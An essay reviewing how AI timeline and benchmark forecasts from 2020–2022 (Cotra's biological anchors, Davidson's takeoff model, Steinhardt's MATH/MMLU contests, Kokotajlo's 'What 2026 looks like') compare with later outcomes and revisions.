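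Cotra also suspected that she was biased in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise her dates too little. But she might have revised them too much, because most of her friends and colleagues already expected AI soon. For two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early. She thought almost everyone else, including most economists, would have called them too early.

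Readers found it odd that the new probabilities imply a chance of 3.75% a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1% a year in the decade after. Cotra answered that the chance rises fastest while spending on training is growing fastest, and that developers could not sustain that growth into the 2040s. Another reader replied that such a sharp drop would be justified only if Cotra were very sure when spending growth would slow.

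### Davidson's model of takeoff speeds

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model that added the missing feedback between AI and research. It tracks the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if using AI for it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

That share depends on the effective compute used to train the best model. Davidson's central estimate was that developers need 100 times more effective compute to go from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do 20%, and a further 10,000 times more to go from 20% to all of them. He based this gap on seven considerations, including how abilities change with model size and how animal behaviour changes with brain size. His central estimate for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods.

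If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes ten years to increase 10,000-fold. In the model, that period is shorter because investors spend far more on chips and research once AI can do a noticeable share of tasks and they see how much money is at stake. AI shortens it further by doing part of the research on hardware and algorithms.

The strength of the research feedback depends on the returns to software. Davidson set these at 1.25, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If AI does all the research, one doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, which gives another 1.25 doublings, then about 1.56, and so on. With returns below 1, each round would be smaller than the last. This simple version assumes that researchers never run short of compute for experiments, which Cotra's reader disputed.

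The acceleration comes late because human work limits the pace as long as AI does only part of the research. When John Crox later ran the model with newer figures, progress barely sped up until AI could do more than 80% of research tasks. Effective compute then rose by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation.

According to Astral Codex Ten, adding this feedback moved the model's median from the early 2050s to 2043. Crox gives the original date as about 2040. The original dates probably differ because Astral Codex Ten reports the median over many uncertain inputs, while Crox reports the result of using the central estimate for each input.

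Crox thought the model was the best tool available but listed several weaknesses. It allows a year for new hardware to enter production but no time to train and deploy new AI systems, which makes the takeoff too fast. It also assumes that AI does every task it could do, though companies may take years to adopt AI. And it assumes that automation rises smoothly with effective compute, without long plateaus or sudden jumps. Matthew Barnett's complaint that Cotra's forecast ignored regulation also applies to this model. He thought governments would probably try to regulate a technology that took decisions out of human hands, and that a 20-year delay would make such forecasts look bad.

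### Crox's re-run of 2025

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. The first replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, or about 12-fold together, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. This change alone moved the forecast date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

Second, he estimated how much of AI research the systems of late 2024 could already do, with a central estimate of 2.5% of tasks. Training those systems with 2022 methods would, by his estimate, have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to full automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, a little over five remained, so the requirement for full automation fell from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032.

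With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's headline date of about 2030 averages an aggressive scenario (2026), a central one (2027–28) and a conservative one (2035).

Faster growth alone brings the model's date only to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers. The other change, to the share of research that AI can do, has a larger effect on its own, and Crox called it the more debatable one. He drew on tests in which AI systems matched human researchers given about four hours on the same task, and on interviews in which researchers expected automation to come mainly through software engineering. Neither measures that share. He also checked his figure against pay. If AI does 1% of the work of a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, the tools should be worth about $5,000 a year, which seemed low to him.

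An error in that share has a fairly small effect on the forecast, because the model works in orders of magnitude. If Crox had chosen 1%, the requirement would have been about 5 × 10³² FLOP, and at 12-fold growth a year, developers would cover the difference in less than five months. The assumed gap of six orders of magnitude matters more, because each additional order of magnitude delays full automation by about 11 months at that growth rate, and by longer if growth slows.

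Crox expected growth to slow as costs rose, and he assumed that the data centre for a frontier model in 2027 would cost about $10 billion. After a reader questioned this figure, he agreed that the data centres would very likely cost more. Amazon's New Carlisle site has since cost an estimated $35 billion.

One of his interim predictions can now be checked. His central scenario had the leading AI companies' revenue growing three- to tenfold in 2025, and his aggressive scenario had it growing about tenfold or more. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that imply nearly sevenfold growth, though she suspects the starting figure was too low and that fivefold is closer. Both numbers fit the central scenario and count against the aggressive one, but the central range is so wide that the match is only mild support.

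### Two sets of growth rates

Alexander took his growth figures from Crox's work, but they differ from Crox's. Crox compares an expected 2.5-fold a year with a measured 12-fold, while Alexander compares 3.6-fold with 10.7-fold.

The measured rates differ mainly because they use different figures for compute growth. Crox multiplies fourfold annual growth in compute by threefold growth in efficiency to get 12, while Alexander multiplies 3.6 by three to get 10.7. The choice of rate makes little difference, because going from the systems of late 2024 to Crox's requirement would take 4.9 years at Crox's rate and 5.2 at Alexander's, not counting any feedback from AI research.

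The expected rates differ more. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the same distance takes 13 years, and at 3.6-fold it takes nine and a half. Crox took the 2.5 from the settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year and algorithms about 1.2-fold, with slow hardware progress making up the rest. Alexander applied 3.6 to both Cotra and Davidson. Cotra's own inputs imply nearly sevenfold growth a year up to 2025, when she expected spending to jump, and 2.5-fold afterwards, so a single figure for her whole forecast falls between these rates. The years after 2025 decide her median date, and 2.5 describes them better, so Alexander's comparison understates how far her forecast underestimated growth.

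### The superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

Changing the inputs can also move the date later. Cotra's model gives a date of about 2090 when it uses the superforecasters' median answers from the 2022 tournament. Hadshar also ran the model with the most aggressive and most conservative ends of the 90% confidence interval for those medians. The table compares these results with Crox's.

| Model | Inputs | Date |
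|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | Her own, 2020 | 2052 |
| Cotra's | Superforecasters, most aggressive | about 2065 |
| Cotra's | Superforecasters, median | about 2090 |
| Cotra's | Superforecasters, most conservative | after 2100 |
| Davidson's | Original | about 2040 |
| Davidson's | Measured growth only | late 2034 |
| Davidson's | Estimate of 2024 automation only | 2032 |
| Davidson's | Both changes | late 2028 |

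Cotra's model gives dates for a training run becoming affordable and Davidson's gives dates for full automation, so only dates from the same model can be compared exactly.

A hand calculation with the medium-horizon anchor shows where the 2090 date comes from. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest training run in 2024 used about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With spending doubling every 8.4 years and the price of compute halving every 4.1 years, affordable compute grows only 29% a year. If better methods can cut the requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP by at most a factor of 100, they reach that limit in about 2031 at the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress. After that, only cheaper chips and larger budgets help, and the largest run meets the reduced requirement in 2089, at a cost of about $7.5 billion.

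Without the limit on algorithmic gains, the same inputs give 2052. The limit, which drew far less discussion than the anchors, delays this date by 37 years. It also explains why Hadshar's results barely changed when she slowed the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress, since the slower rate would reach the same limit a few years later.

The time until training compute reaches the requirement equals the number of orders of magnitude still to cover, divided by the number covered each year. A tenfold error in the requirement therefore shifts the date by two and a half years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but by only 11 months if it grows 12-fold. Critics of the biological anchors focused mostly on the requirement, which was important at the growth rates Cotra assumed but has mattered less because growth turned out faster. If money or chips run short before developers reach the requirement,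 an error in it will again shift the date by several years.

Input swaps are also a poor guide to what the people who supplied the inputs believe. With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. They gave 13% to artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or has a comparably profound effect. Many of them therefore doubted that such AI would make the economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Their answers were not always consistent, since they put the chance of such growth by 2100 at 3%, lower than their figure for 2070.

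### Forecasters without a compute model

People who never used Cotra's model also moved their dates earlier. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asking when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Longterm Wiki, an online compilation, the median answer was 2061 in the first survey, published in 2018, 2059 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

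The median moved only two years earlier between the first two surveys, although language models advanced from curiosities to GPT-3 in that time. In 2022 it was 19 years later than Cotra's revised median. It then moved 12 years earlier in the year that included the release of ChatGPT. Many researchers apparently responded more to a product they could use than to the growth in compute that had made it possible.

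The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, moved further. Longterm Wiki reports that in 2020 it placed artificial general intelligence about 50 years away, or around 2070, and that it later fell to 2031. Cotra's 2020 estimate of 2050 was therefore about 20 years closer to today's forecasts than the Metaculus estimate was. Her lead was probably larger than that, because Metaculus users were forecasting a less demanding event than a tenfold rise in growth and would presumably have dated such a rise even later.

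Some forecasts, however, have moved later. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system. If the earlier figure of 2031 refers to the same question, Metaculus users have since moved their date later by a year or more. The reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* includes a Guardian report about a leading AI expert who had delayed his forecast.

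Some forecasters moved their dates earlier again in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that he now expected it to be a good deal faster, after AI systems completed large software tasks whose results are easy to check. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

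These groups are only a partial control, because some Metaculus users surely read Cotra's report. But the size and timing of the moves suggest that most people would have brought their dates forward after 2022 without any compute model. Cotra's model did give an earlier date in 2020, when the other forecasts had hardly reacted to scaling.

### Cotra's later dates

Cotra has kept moving her dates earlier. In a later exchange with Greenblatt, she implied a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032, for a milestone much weaker than the transformative AI of her 2020 report. Her 2020 model had given transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028 and 9–11% by 2031 or 2032, so the odds in the later forecast were six to ten times higher. One reader who compared the two milestones thought the stronger one would add about two years to his own median.

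By then Cotra was mostly forecasting the automation of AI research, the milestone she had adopted in 2022. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised her expectation as the early 2030s. A secondhand summary of Greenblatt's 2026 post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, gives her date as early 2030. Her medians of 2050, 2040 and the early 2030s are for at least two different events, so the 20-year shift overstates how much earlier she expects any one of them.

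She told 80,000 Hours there was a pretty good chance that the world in 2050 would be as different from today's world as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. In 2020 she had thought there were only about even odds that AI would have started to transform the economy by 2050.

In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Her test was whether the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and still progress at more than three-quarters of its previous rate. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the best human expert in every field. Some forecasters who generally expected AI sooner than she did told her the 10% seemed a bit high.

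Within two months she thought her forecasts for software engineering had been much too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she kept her 10% estimate and said full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. She saw research judgement and creativity as the obstacles, because AI systems still seemed worse at them than human researchers.

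In August 2026, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored ten of her predictions about tasks such as playing a video game or planning a wedding. She estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected in January. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She did not think this should automatically raise her probabilities for the larger events, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

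## Benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022

Cotra's method produced dates decades ahead and, as she conceded in 2022, no clear predictions about the near future. Benchmark forecasts predict scores on particular tests within a few years, so the outcomes of most of those from the early 2020s are already known. Some extended a trend line through the scores of past models, and others were based on the expectations of skilled forecasters.

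### Extending the line from GPT-3

Forecasters who extrapolated trends relied on scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Kaplan's team had trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the next piece of text. As training compute C grew, the loss L fell steadily, following a power law in which L is proportional to C^(−a) and a is a small constant. If a were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%.

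A developer can use such a law to predict a model's loss before paying to train it, but not to predict its score on a test of, say, arithmetic or translation. The prediction also depends on developers continuing to train the same kind of model in the same way. Even within those limits, two of the 2020 formulas conflicted for models above about a trillion parameters. One of them predicted training compute below the minimum of about 6 × N × D FLOP that a model with N parameters needs to train once on D tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word).

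Lukas Finnveden linked loss to test scores in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models and reported their scores in 11 categories of test. All eight had read the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so the small ones scored unusually well for their size. Extrapolating from size would therefore have underestimated the gains from larger models. Finnveden instead put the scores on a scale from random guessing to the best possible result, plotted them against loss, and used a scaling law to convert each loss into compute.

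Most categories improved at similar rates and in nearly straight lines. Scores on arithmetic and word unscrambling stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose steeply, and GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on a test with questions written to fool earlier models. Finnveden extended the trends with both straight lines and S-curves. He preferred the S-curves, which flatten near the top, but thought their forecasts were more likely to be too low than too high.

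He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that five or six orders of magnitude would be enough. With better software, and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years, he expected the eventual cost to be $1–10 billion. He thought such a model could handle customer service and routine office tasks but probably could not automate most of the economy.

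In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to his graphs, and in 2023 he added its successor PaLM 2 and GPT-4. By then he had switched to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which by itself led him to predict faster progress. PaLM 2 appeared to fit the trend, though estimates of its training compute ranged from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4's average score was also on the trend, but it scored above the line on school science questions and below it on reading problems that involve arithmetic.

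The forecast was a mild success. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 tests, and models were already close to the maximum on those four, so a large miss was unlikely. Finnveden judged the results perhaps slightly below trend, because developers had found better methods in the meantime and he had expected GPT-4 to beat a line based on compute alone. His cost estimate now looks too high, since GPT-4's final run cost only about $50 million. But he said he would not be surprised if algorithmic efficiency improved 10- to 100-fold in five years, which is closer to most later measurements than the fourfold gain Cotra assumed.

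Epoch AI tested the approach on more models in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using data from 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall scores followed a fairly smooth S-curve on both MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large set of language tasks. Predictions for single tasks were less reliable but still beat a simple baseline.

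### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best published score on four tests. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. For each test, they gave a probability distribution for the best score as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and shared a prize pool of $5,000. One of the tests was MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students that Steinhardt's group had released earlier that year. The best model at the time could solve 6.9% of them.

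| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH, on the day of the forecast deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had fallen one day earlier, the forecasters' 12.7% would have been too high.

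Their forecasts for later years were much too low. They predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, and the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. In 2021, though, some informed people thought the forecast of 52% was too high. Steinhardt called it wild that the forecasts implied a score of 80% by about 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters in the contest, doubted that models would improve as fast as the crowd expected.

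### The second round

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts. His *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes how his research group spent an hour in July 2022 predicting the best scores for June 2023. The group started from the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month since March 2021. At that rate they would reach 85% by June 2023. But scores on other tests had usually jumped once and then risen more slowly, so Steinhardt guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gave a forecast of 71%.

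The group also listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how much each would help. This also gave 71%, assuming that some large organisation tried. Steinhardt then adjusted for the chance that none would and for the higher forecast on Metaculus, and settled on a median of 73%.

| Forecast made in mid-2022 for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
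| Metaculus | 74% | similar to Steinhardt's |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's MMLU forecast was the clear failure. Steinhardt had pointed out that a developer could reach about 74% just by combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, and the forecasters had a month to revise after he published this. That autumn, Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2%, above their median.

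In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt checked his reasoning as well as his numbers. The 2023 MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. He attributed about 5 points of the gain to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and data, 2 to more data and 8 to training on worked solutions. He subtracted 1 point because the model had seen less mathematical text than Minerva. He had listed most of these sources, but had forgotten that larger models usually read more data and that a new model can be worse in some respects. This check of his reasoning is better evidence of skill than the final number, which could have been right by luck.

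He ranked himself and the Metaculus users roughly level, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. The ranking is tentative because it is based on two tests, and the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030 rather than 2023.

Revising their forecasts did not keep Metaculus users ahead. They later raised their MATH median to 76.3%, further from the result, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. Even their lower quartile, 70.7%, was too high. Their last median for MMLU, 86.6%, was almost exactly right, but judging by how narrow their range was, they had probably already seen GPT-4's score.

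### The tournament's AI questions

The 2022 tournament compared superforecasters' and experts' answers to the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored four that concern AI. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests understanding of long passages of text. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025.

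| Question | Superforecasters' probability of what happened | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on every question, and the superforecasters' were lower than the experts' each time. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. The four ratios multiply to about 65, but the outcomes share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single ratio of about 3.

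The superforecasters had also been slow to notice new results. In the first stage of the tournament, in forecasts from around July 2022, they gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50%. Experts at first forecast much higher scores, possibly because more of them had heard of Minerva. By the final stage the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, though not by enough, and at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress.

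Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One likely reason for the similar accuracy is that experts tended to expect faster change in their own fields than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For 2024, climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

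Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

The correlation between participants' scores on the short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk was close to zero for every kind of risk. The experts' forecasts of AI progress up to 2025 were more accurate, but this is little guide to whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust. The tournament has further questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

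### Olympiad gold by 2025

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had argued over Cotra's report, also disagreed about the Olympiad. In late 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI could win gold by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky, who put more weight on sudden advances, gave at least a 16% chance that one could by the end of 2025. A year later, the tournament's experts gave a figure close to Christiano's.

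The outcome favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of at least two, which is weak evidence about their wider disagreement. He gave only a lower bound, so his actual estimate is unclear.

Metaculus users also underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to a reader of Steinhardt's 2022 results, they had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about ten years, and shortened that to seven after Minerva. AI reached gold in three years.

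### Why careful forecasters were too low

In 2021 the forecasters in the MATH contest had almost no record to extrapolate from, because researchers had published results for only a few models, all of which had scored poorly. Forecasters with so little data should spread probability widely, but the contest's distribution was so narrow that a score of 50% lay far out in its tail. The history of other tests after their publication was a better guide. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to supply the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader who raised this example admitted that he was reasoning with hindsight, but Steinhardt used similar histories a year later, and his estimate from them was within two points of the result.

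The paper that introduced MATH reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, which was a reason to expect slow progress. It concluded that large gains would need better algorithms. That was right, but researchers found better methods within 18 months. Minerva's largest version had nearly nine times as many parameters as the next largest but scored only 7 points higher. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points. This works because a model can go wrong in many ways, so its wrong answers differ from one another while its right answers agree. Minerva was also trained on extra mathematical text and prompted to write out its steps before answering.

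Extending a trend line from GPT-3's scores would not have predicted this, because that assumes people will keep using models in the same way, and GPT-3 answered without writing out steps. Extrapolation worked for averages over many tests, where a technique that helps on one test matters less. It was weakest on single tests with low scores, such as MATH, where forecasters most needed help.

Outsiders also lacked information about what developers were training. One person who entered both Hypermind's contest and the tournament recused himself from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result for months before the public did. This removed the best-informed forecaster from the question. Another reader suggested that such people should forecast anyway, since markets are meant to be accurate, but others answered that doing so would break a promise to OpenAI.

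The contest's design explains at most part of the error. The average payout was about $80 per test, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he did not think it would have fixed his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast by the Samotsvety group, which had a strong record and an interest in AI. The group used software without that limit. Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

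### Where forecasters were too high

The clearest case from 2021 is image recognition under attack. Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a model misidentify it. Models resisted such changes less well than forecasters expected. Steinhardt found this worrying because a safety property had improved more slowly than expected while abilities had improved faster.

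The contest's forecasters also seem to have overestimated training compute. Lifland wrote that the crowd was more confident than he was that compute would keep doubling about every 3.5 months. That trend had probably already ended. If the crowd overestimated compute and still underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU, it must have underestimated what models could do with a given amount of compute.

AI forecasts do not generally underestimate progress. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts had found weak, inconclusive evidence that users expected more progress than occurred, and one forecaster who had been surprised by scores on MATH cited this as a reason not to change long-range dates much because of a few results. According to a study published by Open Philanthropy, Metaculus later examined all 152 of its resolved AI questions and found that its users did significantly better than chance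 but worse than on the site's questions as a whole. This suggests that AI is harder to forecast than most subjects and that forecasts can err in either direction. The large misses of 2021 and 2022 were mostly about language models, the one area that then grew very rapidly.

### Whether a score means the skill

A forecaster who predicts a score correctly may still be wrong about what the model can do. Finnveden warned in 2020 that models often solve tests surprisingly fast by exploiting statistical patterns people do not see. Test makers respond by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong, which makes the test harder but also less like the work people want done. He thought it would be more impressive if a single model reached human level on nearly all the tests after seeing at most 100 examples of each, since it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

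Benchmark scores also depend on whether a model may use tools. In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run short programs. The record without them was 69.6%, and the gap of about 15 points was larger than most of the forecasting errors in the second round. Readers of Steinhardt's results disagreed about whether the higher score should count. One who had helped to collect the human scores argued that it should not, because people had taken the test without calculators, and a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. He did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of its exams allow them. Others thought models should be tested with tools because that is how people will use them.

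The types of problems a model solves can also be more informative than how many it solves. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI paid for, found that Grok 4 was the best model available at laboriously working through moderately hard problems, but that it still tended to use long calculations and rely on existing knowledge.

By 2025 the best models scored close to the maximum on MATH, and a score that Steinhardt had said in 2021 would super-impress him no longer distinguished one developer's best model from another's. MATH problems are self-contained and have one correct answer. Finnveden had cautioned that even perfect scores on the tests of 2020 would give little direct evidence that a model could form long plans or have new scientific ideas. METR's later time horizons are closer to ordinary work because they are based on tasks that take people hours.

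## The scenario “What 2026 Looks Like”, written in 2021

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a forecast without probabilities. It describes the years 2022 to 2026 as a historian might look back on them, covering products, prices, political quarrels and changes of mood. Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wrote it for a workshop on such scenarios. He later founded the AI Futures Project and was lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*.

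### One year at a time

Kokotajlo first wrote a history of 2022. He then treated that history as fact, wrote the most plausible 2023 he could think of, and continued year by year to 2026. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending first and arranging the story to reach it, as he said most authors do. Several parts seemed implausible to him, but he kept them because he could think of nothing more plausible.

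This procedure doesn't always find the most likely story. Suppose 2022 can go two ways, A with a 60% chance and B with a 40% chance. After A, 2023 can go three equally likely ways, while after B one version of 2023 has a 90% chance. An author who always takes the most likely next step chooses A and gets a two-year story with a 20% chance, even though the most likely story through B has a 36% chance.

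Any story this detailed is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, 28 should be right on average, but the chance that all of them are right is about 0.04%. Kokotajlo expected events to diverge quickly from his account. He asked anyone who would hold that against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario that they had written in 2021.

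### Chatbots, hype and revenue

In the scenario's 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind have models of similar size that learn from images and video as well as text. They train these models further for particular uses, such as answering questions or chatting. People pay for chatbots because they are fun, though intellectuals consider them shallow. Programmers begin to combine many calls to a model into what Kokotajlo called a bureaucracy, in which each call handles part of a larger job. His example was an assistant that, when told to buy a USB stick, searches the web, compares prices and places the order. People dream of such assistants, but the existing ones are not much use.

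The scenario's timing was close, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but the real models were slightly less capable than it described. When a reader doubted that GPT-3 was obsolete yet, Kokotajlo answered that there was pretty much no reason to use the original any more. He conceded that the models available to the public in December 2022 were somewhat worse than he had expected.

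In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2023, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters, take a year to train and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The hype is "insane", most of the new apps do not work yet, and revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so. Collier (2026) reviewed the scenario with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. She judged the cost and revenue predictions correct, since training had cost more than $100 million and OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023.

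The revenue claim was clearly correct. The cost claim was less exact, because GPT-4's final training run probably cost about $50 million, and "hundreds of millions" is right only if it includes earlier experiments. It was still a better guide than the superforecasters' estimate, a year later, that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million.

Kokotajlo had also started from a low estimate of the market. The day after posting, he learned that Chinese chatbots already earned $420 million a year and that one forecast put the global market's growth at around 30% a year, from about $2 billion. He added a note predicting that it would grow faster than that.

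### Bigger models, notes to self and chips

In the scenario's 2024, companies stop building substantially bigger models and spend their money on improving the ones they have. The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reader of *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which grades the scenario's first three years, pointed out that xAI trained Grok-2 in 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

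The grader ranked the claim that developers would stop scaling among the three most impressive in the scenario, but Collier treated it as a miss because developers did train some bigger models that year. Both judgments are defensible, since most leading models stayed near GPT-4's compute while the largest runs kept growing.

Kokotajlo also described models that write notes to themselves, so that each step of their work can draw on the last. Researchers now call this technique chain of thought, and it was among the methods behind Minerva's jump in score on MATH in 2022. Kokotajlo expected little of it by 2024. In his story the models lose track of the task, go off in silly directions and end up producing gibberish.

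For 2025, "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted that making models bigger would be "not what's cool anymore". In the scenario, developers instead let models run longer before answering, inside bureaucracies trained with reinforcement learning. This describes the move towards post-training that led to GPT-5 well, though developers began it slightly earlier, around September 2024.

His record on chips is mixed. He wrote that by 2024 the United States and China would be in a full-on chip battle, with export controls and tariffs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* counts this as a timing error, because the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. The passage is defensible because it describes the situation in 2024, not when the battle started. But his accounts of 2022 and 2023 mention no such controls.

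The scenario was wrong about chip supply. In the story, manufacturers build enough factories by 2024 to ease the chip shortage, and a new shortage follows in 2026. The grader found that seven chip factories had opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier said the shortage got worse instead, especially for the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips.

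Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth. He said that factories were one case among many, and that he had also written that self-driving cars and drone delivery would not arrive soon. The scenario makes too few physical predictions to settle the matter, but the one physical industry he expected to expand fast grew more slowly than he predicted.

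### Games and assistants

The scenario's milestone for 2025 is AI that matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. Developers achieve this by placing a large model inside a bigger system and training the whole system on games. In 2026, the same technology produces assistants that do paid work and companions that play and discuss video games with their users.

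The program Cicero played Diplomacy well in late 2022, three years earlier than in the scenario. Kokotajlo thought this success generalised less than the one he had imagined. He recalled that Cicero's makers had kept it anonymous because human players who knew it was an AI could probably have talked it into giving up its resources.

Games did not lead to assistants either. Developers trained their agents on mathematics, programming and web research instead. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business case. Following the images of a video game in real time takes a lot of expensive computation, and a ChatGPT that could play Minecraft would not earn OpenAI much more money.

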